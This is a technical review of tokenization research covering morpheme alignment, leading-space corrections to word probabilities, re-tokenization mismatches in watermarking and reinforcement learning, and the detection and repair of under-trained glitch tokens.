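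They propose a score that needs no list of correct splits. It uses grammatical labels, such as "plural" or "past tense", which exist for 169 languages. A statistical model from early machine translation learns how strongly each token predicts each label, and a tokenizer scores well if its tokens reliably go with particular labels. In nine of the ten languages tested, the main version of this score correlated strongly with boundary recall. But its correlation with precision was mostly negative, so the score is a poor test of whether a tokenizer makes too many cuts.

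### Telugu and the choice of algorithm

Training new models and changing only the tokenizer is more informative. Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy trained 72 small BERT models in Telugu, Hindi and English. BERT models learn by predicting hidden words in a text, and these had 8.5 million parameters each, not counting the embeddings.

They compared BPE with another common algorithm, Unigram. Where BPE builds its vocabulary up through merges, Unigram starts with a very large set of possible tokens and removes the ones that contribute least to predicting the training text. In some versions, a program called Morfessor first split the text into likely morphemes, and the tokenizer then learned its vocabulary from the split text. The average scores for Telugu across all tasks were:

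| Tokenizer | 8,192 entries | 16,384 entries | 50,277 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Morfessor, then BPE | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Unigram | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Morfessor, then Unigram | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Splitting the text into morphemes before tokenizing raised BPE's score by about 2 points, while switching from BPE to Unigram raised it by between 7 and 11.5. With Unigram, splitting into morphemes raised the score slightly for the smallest vocabulary and lowered it for the other two.

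Alignment correlated moderately with the average score (rank correlation of 0.47 for F1). Vemula and colleagues found that, after accounting for the choice of algorithm, alignment still predicted performance on tasks that depend on sentence structure, such as labelling parts of speech and parsing, but not on the other tasks. They call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only 18 tokenizers.

Some of Unigram's advantage could come from splitting words at more meaningful boundaries. In a Telugu verb form meaning "we depend", BPE split the stem in two while Unigram kept it whole, and both missed the boundary between the two suffixes. But if matching meaningful boundaries were the main reason for Unigram's advantage, Morfessor should have helped BPE much more than it did.

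Unigram's advantage may also be smaller than this study suggests. In Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, two of the same researchers trained BERT models with 12 million parameters. Unigram beat BPE in Telugu by only 0.1 to 2.6 points, depending on the task, and BPE did better on English sentiment analysis.

The newer study does support a small benefit from alignment. Using Morfessor before BPE raised the Telugu parsing score from 66.3 to 69.2 but made almost no difference to parsing in English or Hindi. One would expect this if morpheme boundaries mainly help with grammar in agglutinative languages.

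### The Turkish study

Altinok trained tokenizers with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 entries on Turkish corpora of three sizes, then trained a BERT model with each. The tokenizers used WordPiece, a relative of BPE that chooses merges by how much they improve the likelihood of the training text. Altinok concludes that models perform better when token boundaries align better with meaningful boundaries in words, and that this alignment and performance on sentiment analysis and grammaticality judgments all peak at vocabularies of around 20,000 to 32,000 entries.

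The study's results offer little support for this. Average alignment was highest at 32,000 entries, with an F1 of 0.68, and fell to 0.61 at 52,000. But sentiment analysis performance was best at 52,000 or 128,000 entries for every corpus. With tokenizers trained on the smallest corpus, going from 32,000 to 52,000 entries reduced alignment on common nouns from 0.72 to 0.66 but raised the parsing score from 0.43 to 0.68. At 20,000 entries, two of the three tokenizers cut nearly every test word into single letters, so the results are weak evidence about that size.

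Altinok also used linguistic software to split words into morphemes, then tested these as tokens in an older type of neural network. This model reached an F1 of about 0.75 at finding names and dates in text, compared with 0.70 for single letters and 0.5 for whole words. The best BERT model with WordPiece scored 0.73 on the same task. The morpheme result is encouraging, but the two models differ in much more than their tokens.

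### When the model learns its own cuts

Some models have no fixed tokenizer and learn to segment text while they learn to predict it. If morphemes were the best units for prediction, these models should learn to use them. Vemula and Krishnamurthy trained two such designs in 18 languages. A subword segmental language model (SSLM) adds up the probabilities of every possible segmentation of a word. An H-Net takes raw bytes as input and learns to predict the boundaries between chunks.

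The two designs produced very different cuts. The H-Nets had alignment F1 scores below 0.1 in every language, partly because they cut mostly at spaces and rarely inside words. The SSLMs' scores ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. They matched morphemes better than BPE did, but in many languages not as well as Unigram or Morfessor.

The SSLMs sometimes learned morpheme boundaries and later lost them. In English, the model split "reaping" into rea + ping at training step 2,200, but into reap + ing from step 2,950 onward. In Tamil, it split one word at its morpheme boundary by step 450, but by step 7,150 it was cutting through the stem. Average alignment with morphemes in Tamil also rose and then fell, ending at about 0.3. For this model, morphemes were apparently not the most useful units for predicting Tamil.

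Each of these models had only 2 to 3 million parameters and about 250,000 sentences of training text. The SSLM's tokens were also limited to five characters, which forced it to cut long stems. A larger model with longer tokens might learn different units.

Vemula and Krishnamurthy then split text with the SSLM before training ordinary tokenizers and BERT models on it. This reduced the average perplexity in Telugu from 9.92 to 2.92. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token, so lower is better, but Poelman and colleagues warn against comparing it across tokenizers. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. If the same word is split into two tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, the perplexity is 10, although the model is no better at predicting the word. The gains on actual tasks were much smaller. With BPE, the Telugu parsing score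 rose from 66.3 to 66.8, and the part-of-speech tagging score barely changed.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

BERT models with a few million parameters may not be a good guide to larger language models. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with about a billion parameters each, not counting embeddings. The models differed only in their tokenizers, which included those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They had the same design and data sources, and any token in more than one vocabulary started with the same embedding in each model.

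Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the amount of text depended on the tokenizer. It was about 100 gigabytes with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. The researchers considered this fairer than giving every model the same text, which would have required many more training steps for some models than for others.

They tested the models on simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, then altered the text in realistic ways. For example, they typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard, so that "ş" became "s". The models with ByT5 and with TokenMonster, which looks ahead before choosing a token, handled the changes much better than those with standard tokenizers. ByT5 has only 259 entries and cuts between all bytes, which gives it perfect recall but very low precision, so good alignment is evidently not necessary for handling altered text.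 But the tokenizers differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models with custom tokenizers to find which tokenizer properties predict performance. The best guides to how well a model predicts text were measures of how evenly the tokenizer uses its vocabulary and how predictable its token sequences are. Task accuracy was related to more specific properties, such as how the tokenizer splits numbers and line breaks.

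Meister cites a causal estimate by Lesci and colleagues (2025) that adding a string to the vocabulary can make a model up to 17 times more likely to produce it than if it were two tokens. The estimate concerns the string's probability, not how well the model understands it, but it suggests that whether a word has its own token can matter more than where the word is split.

### Do aligned tokens give cleaner representations?

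None of these studies trained probes or sparse autoencoders on models that differ only in how well their tokens match morphemes. The closest evidence comes from Soler and colleagues (2024). According to Meister, they found that splits preserving morphemes tend to give better representations of words in context than splits that break up the root.

Altinok's study explains some individual predictions, including one for a Turkish sentence with the ungrammatical word "kullanmabilen". The tokenizer with 2,000 entries split the word into its morphemes, kullan + ma + bil + en, while the one with 32,000 entries split it into kullanma + bilen. The study used LIME, an explanation method that hides parts of the input to see how the prediction changes. LIME spread the importance over the four morphemes but concentrated it on the two larger pieces, so the split that matched the morphemes gave the less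 clear explanation. However, this is a single sentence, and both models scored zero at judging grammaticality, so there was little for LIME to explain.

Alignment does affect which tokens a researcher should read. In kitap + lar + ımız + da, the plural has its own token, while in kitaplar + ımızda it shares one with "book". The model may represent the plural equally well in both cases, but a probe that reads only the token "lar" would miss it in the second, which is another reason to read the word's last token instead. Even a grammatical split doesn't guarantee that the model will rebuild the word. Llama 2, for example, fails to rebuild "shown" from show + n.

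The TokSuite models would allow a direct test, since they include Turkish and are publicly available. A researcher could train a probe for the plural or for negation in each model and compare its accuracy on words whose tokens match the morphemes and words whose tokens don't. If the two groups of words were equally common, comparing them within the same model would avoid most of the problems of comparing different tokenizers.

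## Spaces at token boundaries and output that re-encodes differently

Most tokenizers attach a space to the token after it, so a common word usually has two vocabulary entries with separate embeddings, one with the space and one without. As a result, a token can also show where a word starts but not where it ends. After " mat", the next token could be " in", which starts a new word, or "ron", which turns "mat" into "matron".

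Land and Meister (2026) counted how often OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer stores the same word as several different tokens. A word can have up to six forms: lower case, capitalised or all capitals, each with or without a leading space. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k_base stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them have all six. A rare form of a common word may get very little training.

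The tokenizer can also split a word differently depending on whether a space precedes it. " together" is one token with the space, but without it the word becomes two tokens, "to" and "gether". For 5,178 words, one form is a single token and the other is two or more. A leading space can also change how well a tokenizer seems to match morphemes. Land and Meister scored a BPE tokenizer on English words, counting words left whole as correct, and got 0.19 without a leading space and 0.70 for the same words with one.

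### Measuring the probability of a word

Researchers use word probabilities to test models on grammar and to predict how long people take to read each word. They usually calculate a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Oh and Schuler (2024) show in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that this gives wrong results when tokens start with a space.

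They compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" + "ron", so the usual method gives

P(matron) = P( mat) × P(ron | mat)

If a word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, "matron" (" mat" followed by "ron") can never score higher than " mat", even when "matron" fits the sentence far better. This method counts the same probability once for "mat" and again for "matron", so the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than 1. For example, if the model gives " mat" a probability of 1 and then gives "ron" a probability of 1, both words get a probability of 1.

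The correction includes the space after a word and leaves out the one before it:

corrected P(word) = P(word) × P(space next | text up to and including the word) / P(space next | text before the word)

Here "space next" means that the next token starts with a space. Researchers calculate the probability of this by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to all such tokens. The model computes these anyway, so the correction needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

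Suppose that after "I was a", the model gives " mat" a probability of 0.01, and that "ron" then has a probability of 0.95. The chance that the next token starts with a space is 0.98 after "a", 0.04 after "mat", 0.98 after "matron" and about 1 after "in". Finally, " in" has a probability of 0.02 after "mat". These numbers are invented, but they show how the correction works. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, is in bits:

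| Word | Usual probability | Surprisal | Corrected probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matron | 0.0095 | 6.7 | 0.0095 | 6.7 |
| mat | 0.0100 | 6.6 | 0.0004 | 11.3 |
| in (after "mat") | 0.0200 | 5.6 | 0.5000 | 1.0 |

The usual method gives "mat" a slightly higher probability than "matron", when "matron" is about 23 times more likely. It also assigns high surprisal to "in", although the unexpected word is "mat". The correction hardly changes the total surprisal of "mat in", so it matters much more for individual words than for whole texts.

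Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same error independently. They point out that the first word of a text needs a different correction, since it usually has no leading space. Researchers also have to decide whether punctuation ends a word.

The correction has the largest effect where a space is unlikely. In one of Oh and Schuler's test sentences, GPT-2 gives a high probability to a comma after "room", but the next word is "turned". The usual method assigns the surprisal from the missing comma to "turned", while the correction assigns it to "room". With the correction, the models predicted less of a slowdown on the two words after "turned". Language models already underestimate how much such sentences slow people down, so the underestimate is larger than it had seemed.

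Corrected probabilities predicted ordinary reading times slightly worse in Oh and Schuler's analysis and slightly better in Pimentel and Meister's, even though both used the same two collections of texts. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the two papers used different statistical models. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses with corrected probabilities, the measurements changed but the conclusions did not.

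### Prompts that end in the wrong place

A prompt that stops in the middle of a word can make the model assign a very low probability to the right continuation. In the small vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the tokenizer encodes "lowest" as low + est. If a prompt stops at "lowes", the tokenizer produces low + es. The next letter should be "t", but the token "t" never follows the token "es" in the training data, because the tokenizer always merges them into "est".

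A space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem. In "The capital of France is " the final space becomes a token of its own. The model learned to write " Paris" with the space included, which would produce two spaces here. "Paris" without the space gives the right text, but in a token sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. Real models give such sequences some probability, so they often write "Paris" anyway, but they may write something else.

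The simplest remedy is to remove the trailing space and let the model generate it. A more general remedy, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to start with the removed characters. If the prompt ends in "lowes", token healing removes "es", and the model can then generate either "es" or "est". Removing one token isn't always enough, because the letters that follow can also change earlier token boundaries. A more thorough method adds up the probabilities of all token sequences whose text begins with the prompt.

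Chat models mostly avoid this problem because the user's message ends with a special token that never merges with its neighbours. The problem still affects base models, code completion and replies that a developer has started for the model.

### Marking word boundaries explicitly

Land and Meister propose a tokenizer that marks the start and end of every word with a special symbol, written here as a slash. It works in three steps:

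1. Put a marker on each side of every word, so "the cat" becomes /the/ /cat/.
2. Remove any single space between two markers, which gives /the//cat/.
3. Learn the vocabulary from the marked text with BPE or another algorithm.

The tokenizer decodes by turning each pair of adjacent markers into a space and deleting the remaining markers. "The" and "the" can also share a vocabulary entry if the tokenizer uses two more symbols, one for a capitalised word and one for a word in all capitals. The design draws on outside researchers' attempts to reconstruct the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models, but isn't identical to that tokenizer.

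Punctuation needs a separate rule because if the comma in "the, cat" had markers on both sides, the text would decode to "the , cat", with an extra space before the comma. The tokenizer therefore marks punctuation only on a side that borders a space. The best versions treat numbers the same way.

With the usual convention, entries that differ only by a leading space made up 18% to 39% of the vocabulary, depending on the language and algorithm. The markers removed all of these duplicates. Marking only words made the text about 9% less compact, but marking punctuation and numbers as well brought average compactness across six languages to within 1% of the usual convention.

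Land and Meister then trained models with 298 million parameters, using three random seeds for each setup. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better and, unlike perplexity, allows comparisons between tokenizers. The results with BPE were:

| Tokenizer | English | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual leading spaces | 0.8853 | 0.5503 | 0.8543 |
| Markers on words only | −0.0085 | −0.0071 | +0.0003 |
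| Markers on words, punctuation and numbers | −0.0053 | −0.0068 | +0.0003 |
| The same, with capitalisation symbols | −0.0060 | −0.0081 | +0.0003 |

The lower rows show the change from the first row. The improvements in English and Russian are statistically significant but small, at most about 1.5%. Korean had the most duplicates and didn't improve, so removing duplicates probably isn't the whole explanation. The markers also show where words end, and the experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of removing duplicates.

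An explicit end marker should make the correction for word probabilities unnecessary, since Pimentel and Meister show that it isn't needed when a tokenizer consistently marks word endings. But the vocabulary can still have up to four entries for each word piece, depending on which sides have markers. Prompts that stop mid-word would also remain a problem, because the tokenizer would mark the unfinished word as complete.

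### Text that comes back as different tokens

A model can write a word in tokens that the tokenizer would not have chosen. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes " nobody" as two tokens, " no" and "body". The tokenizer encodes " nobody" as one token, so anyone who saves the text and encodes it again gets a different sequence from the one the model wrote.

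They generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with three models and checked how many came back as different tokens:

| Tokens generated | Llama 2 7B (English) | Swallow 7B (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 7B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Most long texts from two of the models contained at least one mismatch, but mismatches affected only about 0.2% to 0.6% of tokens. Many were also temporary. Qwen2.5 and Swallow often generated only part of a character, which looked like a mismatch until the next token completed it. More than 80% of their mismatches disappeared this way, compared with 9% for Llama 2.

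Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found much lower rates. They tested four models on addition and school maths problems, with 2,048 answers for each model and setting. Qwen2.5 0.5B had mismatches in up to 5.2% of its answers to the maths problems, but no other combination exceeded 0.4%, and at most 0.08% of tokens differed in any setting. The tasks and models differ from Yan and Murawaki's. The counting also differs, because Dong and Qin left out answers that stopped in the middle of a character or spelled out a special token, while some of the mismatches in Llama 2's texts came from special tokens.

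Developers can prevent mismatches during generation. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes a method that rejects any token that would make the sequence non-canonical and divides its probability among the remaining tokens. Vieira and colleagues propose a similar method and a model design that can produce only canonical sequences but requires training. Their methods also improved how well several models predicted new text.

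### Watermarks and hidden messages

A common type of watermark uses a secret key and the previous token to select part of the vocabulary, then makes the model favour tokens from that part. The detector encodes the finished text and checks whether it contains more of these tokens than expected by chance. If the model wrote " no" + "body", the detector instead checks " nobody", a single token the model never generated. It may also check the next token against the wrong part of the vocabulary, because the previous token has changed.

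A few mismatches only weaken the watermark signal, since the detector counts tokens across the whole text. Yan and Murawaki propose waiting a few tokens to see whether a mismatch disappears and, if it doesn't, going back to choose a different token. They report that this made watermarks easier to detect overall and more robust to attacks.

Mismatches do more damage in steganography, which hides a message in the choice of tokens, because one wrong token can corrupt everything after it. When Yan and Murawaki hid 128-bit messages without correcting for mismatches, recovery failed for about 10% of texts from Llama 2, 7% from Qwen2.5 and 5% from Swallow. Checking every candidate token during generation removed these failures.

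### Reasoning and tool use

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, argue that different tokens for the same word can also cause reasoning errors. In more than 11,000 trials, they asked open models to replace bracketed words in news articles. Sometimes a model wrote the same word in different tokens, such as un + bel + ievable for "unbelievable". They call these cases "phantom edits" and conclude that the model treats the new tokens as a replacement for the word.

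The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model may have copied the word and happened to use different tokens. In some cases the text also differs by a missing space or an added line break. The brackets could produce part of the effect, because a bracket before a word can change whether the word's token includes a space.

A clearer problem arises when a model works in several steps, as when an AI agent sends a request to a tool, such as a calculator, and then reads the result. Many systems save the conversation as text and encode it again before each step, so the model may read its own earlier words as different tokens from the ones it generated. NVIDIA's documentation lists this as one of three reasons the probabilities computed during training differ from those computed during generation.

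### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely. If the training program receives only text, it has to tokenize that text again, and it may then adjust the probability of tokens that the model never chose. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 blog post from the team behind Microsoft Research's agent-training framework Agent Lightning, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, which the tokenizer then encodes as HAV + ING.

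The post names two further causes, both of which can change the text itself. Software may reformat a tool request when reading and rewriting it, and different programs may format the same conversation differently. The Agent Lightning team says this drift makes training unstable, but gives no measurements.

Dong and Qin measured the effect on a single training update. They computed one update from a batch of answers as the model wrote them and another from the same answers with some tokens split in two. They then compared the distance between these updates with the distance between updates from two different batches:

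R = distance after splitting tokens / distance after changing the batch

For Qwen2.5 0.5B on three-digit addition, splitting one random token per answer (about one token in 25) gave an R of 0.556, meaning the update moved more than half as far as it would have with entirely different answers. Splitting the earliest possible token gave an R of 0.715, and splitting the latest gave 0.433.

These results show that training is sensitive to segmentation, but the usual effect is much smaller, because Dong and Qin split at least 3% of tokens, compared with at most 0.08% for natural mismatches. They also trained 18 pairs of models on maths problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens did better in 14 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all 18, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. Natural mismatches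 alone therefore seem unlikely to affect training much, at least on tasks like these.

Mismatches between a model's original tokens and its re-encoded output are easy to avoid. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends keeping the original token IDs and never encoding the output again. The training program can still decode the tokens to read a tool request, but it adds only the tool's reply to the saved sequence. This works if adding a reply leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true for the chat formats of 18 of the 19 model families tested. The exception, Qwen3, needed a one-line fix.

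### Recomputing activations from a transcript

Researchers often save a model's output as text and later run the model on it again to study its activations. If the model wrote " nobody" as the two tokens " no" and "body", the original run had two positions, each with its own residual-stream vectors. The tokenizer encodes the saved text as the single token " nobody", so the new run has only one position there. Attention carries the difference forward, so the vectors at later positions can change too, even where the tokens are the same.

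Re-encoding a model's output matters most in studies of how the model reached an answer. Suppose a model writes "347" as three single-digit tokens. It computes each digit in a separate step and can use the earlier digits to work out the later ones. If the tokenizer then encodes "347" as one token, running the model on the re-encoded text makes it look as if the model produced the whole number at once. A probe might work better on this new run, because it was trained on text encoded by the tokenizer, but it would be reading activations that did not exist when the model wrote the answer.

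Saving the token IDs solves this problem, as long as researchers also save the full context. Some chat formats delete a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the final transcript may lack text that was in the context when the model generated a response.

The activations may not match exactly even when the tokens are identical. Yao, Liu and colleagues ran the same model in two programs, one for generating text and one for training. The two programs gave some tokens very different probabilities, in extreme cases 1 in one and 0 in the other.

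Small numerical differences can have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models because they can change which few of the model's many subnetworks process a token. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, which picks 8 of 256 subnetworks in each layer. They recorded the token IDs and subnetwork choices during generation and reused both in training, which reduced the average gap in log-probability between generation and training from 0.021 to 0.013. They attribute part of the remaining gap to numerical differences between the generation and training programs.

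## Rare and under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens hardly ever occur in the text a model trains on, so the model learns almost nothing about them. A glitch token is any token that makes a model behave abnormally, for example by failing to repeat it. Many under-trained tokens are glitch tokens, but recent studies use "glitch token" so broadly that most of the tokens they count probably cause abnormal behavior for reasons other than under-training.

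### SolidGoldMagikarp

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were sorting the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters of related words. A few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " attRot", kept turning up near the centres of unrelated clusters. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) reports that OpenAI's models often couldn't repeat these strings and instead wrote a different word, stopped early, avoided the question or insulted the user.

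A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), compared 85 of these tokens with ordinary words and random strings of letters and digits. The table shows how often three models repeated each kind correctly:

| Model | Anomalous tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

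The nonsense strings were almost certainly absent from the training data, but the models could repeat them because the tokenizer splits them into short, familiar pieces. So the anomalous strings' strange appearance did not cause the problem.

A space before a word could determine whether ChatGPT repeated it correctly. When a user asked it to repeat "rawdownload" in quotation marks, it answered "LL", but without the quotation marks it repeated the word correctly. The discussion below *SolidGoldMagikarp II* explains that the tokenizer has a single token for "rawdownload" but splits the word into " raw" and "download" when it follows a space. Quotation marks might also change how a model reads a request, but the researchers found that the tokens predicted the result across many versions of the prompt.

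Readers of the first post traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of one of its most active members, some of whom had posted more than 100,000 times. Outsiders without access to OpenAI's data inferred that the tokenizer's training data probably included these comments, so BPE merged the usernames into single tokens. The developers then probably left the comments out of the model's own training data.

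A model can't properly read a token that never appears in its training text, because the token's input embedding never receives a useful update. The model also has trouble writing the token. Since it is never the correct next token, the model learns to give it a very low probability.

OpenAI apparently patched ChatGPT soon after the first posts, but similar cases kept appearing. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023) describes GPT-4 misreading part of another counter's username as "jndl" or "JDL". His *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) linked to tests in which these models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Tang and colleagues cite 2026 user reports of similar behavior in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

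### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to search a whole vocabulary for under-trained tokens. It has three steps:

1. Decode every entry to text and encode it again. Set aside entries that contain only part of a character and entries that the tokenizer never produces, since neither kind works in an automatic test prompt.
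2. Rank the remaining entries by how little training their embeddings seem to have had.
3. Take the top 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. If the token's probability stays below 1% in every prompt, count it as confirmed.

The ranking depends on the model's design. Many models have separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. In these models, only weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks weights slightly at each step, affects the input embedding of a token that never appears in the input. The embedding shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value, so Land and Bartolo measure its length.

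Other models use one table for both purposes. Training lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct next token, so the embeddings of tokens that are never correct all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector u. They then calculate each token's distance from it:

distance(i) = 1 − cos(eᵢ, u)

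Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i. A small distance suggests that the token is under-trained.

In OLMo, an open model with public training data, these measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in training. Prompting OLMo with every suitable token confirmed 191 as under-trained, only slightly more than prompting with just the top 2% ranked by these measures, so the ranking misses few of the worst cases.

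Their 2024 results included these models:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 0.35% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 1.62% |

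The GPT-NeoX rows support the explanation that under-training comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX's developers trained both on the same corpus, and only 10 tokens were confirmed as under-trained. OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer with different training data, and 178 tokens were confirmed. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed for GPT-J but not for GPT-2, although both models use the same tokenizer.

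The number of under-trained tokens also depends on the model, so the mismatch can't fully explain it. Gemma 2B had four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B, although the two models share a vocabulary.

### Traces of the training data

A string can get its own vocabulary entry even if every occurrence in the tokenizer's training data comes from one document. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, an open coding model, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its strangest tokens to their sources. Several long strings of run-together placeholder Latin came from one document demonstrating how long a Java variable name can be. "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect name, came from a file of solutions to a word game.

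The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o contains phrases that apparently come from Chinese lottery advertisements. Under-trained tokens can also reveal where a model came from. One of Mistral's closed models couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which was consistent with other evidence that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model.

Other under-trained tokens are left over from merging, like "safeguar" from "safeguard". GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome", which was merged further to form the username " TheNitromeFan".

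One way to reduce under-training is to fill the end of the vocabulary with common phrases instead of rare words. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) built two tokenizers for Indian languages, English and code that shared the first 90% of their entries. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE, while the other could merge across spaces and so add phrases such as "in the morning". They trained a one-billion-parameter model with each and looked for tokens whose embeddings were close to those of unused entries. The tokenizer with phrases had far fewer of them. This makes sense because, late in BPE training, the remaining word pieces are rare, while many phrases are common. But the comparison uses only embeddings, so it doesn't show how many of these tokens cause errors.

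### Repeating, spelling and counting

The figures for 2026 look much worse. Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat every vocabulary entry, spell it out character by character, and count its characters. They call an entry a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8 27B, a 2026 model.

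They also report how many entries fail under narrower definitions:

| Definition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Fails to repeat or spell | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Fails any of the three tests | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Even the narrowest definition gives 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Tang and colleagues require an exact match, so a model fails if it repeats a word but drops the leading space. Land and Bartolo saw models do this often and varied their prompts to allow for it. They also confirmed a token only if the model gave it almost no probability in every prompt. They left out fragments of characters, which Tang and colleagues include.

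Spelling and counting errors have even less to do with under-training. Since embeddings don't contain spelling, a model can represent a common word's meaning accurately and still miscount its letters. Across the ten models Tang and colleagues tested, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test.

Tang and colleagues reply that models pass this test on at least 80% of their vocabularies, which suggests that the failures are specific to certain tokens. But a model that is generally poor at counting would also fail on only some tokens, since long words are harder to count than short ones. A model's ability clearly matters, because Llama 3.1 70B has about 6,000 fewer glitch tokens than the 8B version, even though they share the same vocabulary.

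The 17% is therefore best read as the share of entries that this model can't reliably copy, spell and measure. The severely under-trained share is probably closer to Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, although their strict threshold misses milder cases.

### "fortawesome" and "rastructure"

Some of these failures do affect meaning. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a name connected with a popular library of website icons. Written with a space, as "fort awesome", the name is split into ordinary tokens, and the model describes the icon library. Without the space, it is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. So the model has learned about the library but doesn't connect it with this token.

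The obvious repair for a glitch token is to delete the merge that creates it, which leaves the word in smaller pieces but can also split longer words that the model handles correctly. In Qwen3.8's vocabulary, for example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" by first forming the token "rastructure" and then joining it to the letters in front. If a developer deletes the merge that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens instead of one, and the model, which had handled the word correctly, fails at least one test.

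Tang and colleagues deleted the final merge of every glitch token in Llama 3.1 8B. This repaired about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300 others, so the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. The same change in Qwen3.8 raised the share from 11.86% to 12.74%.

### Replacing only the faulty token

Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer alone. It prepares a replacement for each glitch token in advance:

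1. List the ways to build the same bytes from entries that passed all three tests, adding at most eight tokens.
2. Use a quick estimate of how reliable the pieces are to choose up to eight candidates.
3. Test these candidates in full prompts and pick the best one.
4. Confirm it with new prompts, or keep the original token if it fails.

When the glitch token later appears in a user's text, the software replaces its ID with the stored sequence. The word "infrastructure" is unaffected because it still has its own token, which the software never replaces.

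Across ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens. The software doesn't change normal tokens, so none of them got worse. A replacement could still affect the words around it, so Tang and colleagues asked three models questions about neighbouring words. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The repair changes how the text is split into tokens, but not the text itself or the model's weights. If the model can then handle the word, the fault must lie in how it processes the original token, not in a lack of knowledge about the word. For an under-trained token, the most likely cause is its embedding.

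However, the 85% overstates how many tokens had a faulty embedding. Splitting a word into shorter pieces should make it easier to spell and count, even if the model has learned the word well. That effect can't explain most of the repairs, because the method also repaired 82% of the tokens that failed the repetition test. Trying several candidates per token also raises the repair rate. With only one, the rate for Qwen3.8 fell from 87.5% to 71.8%.

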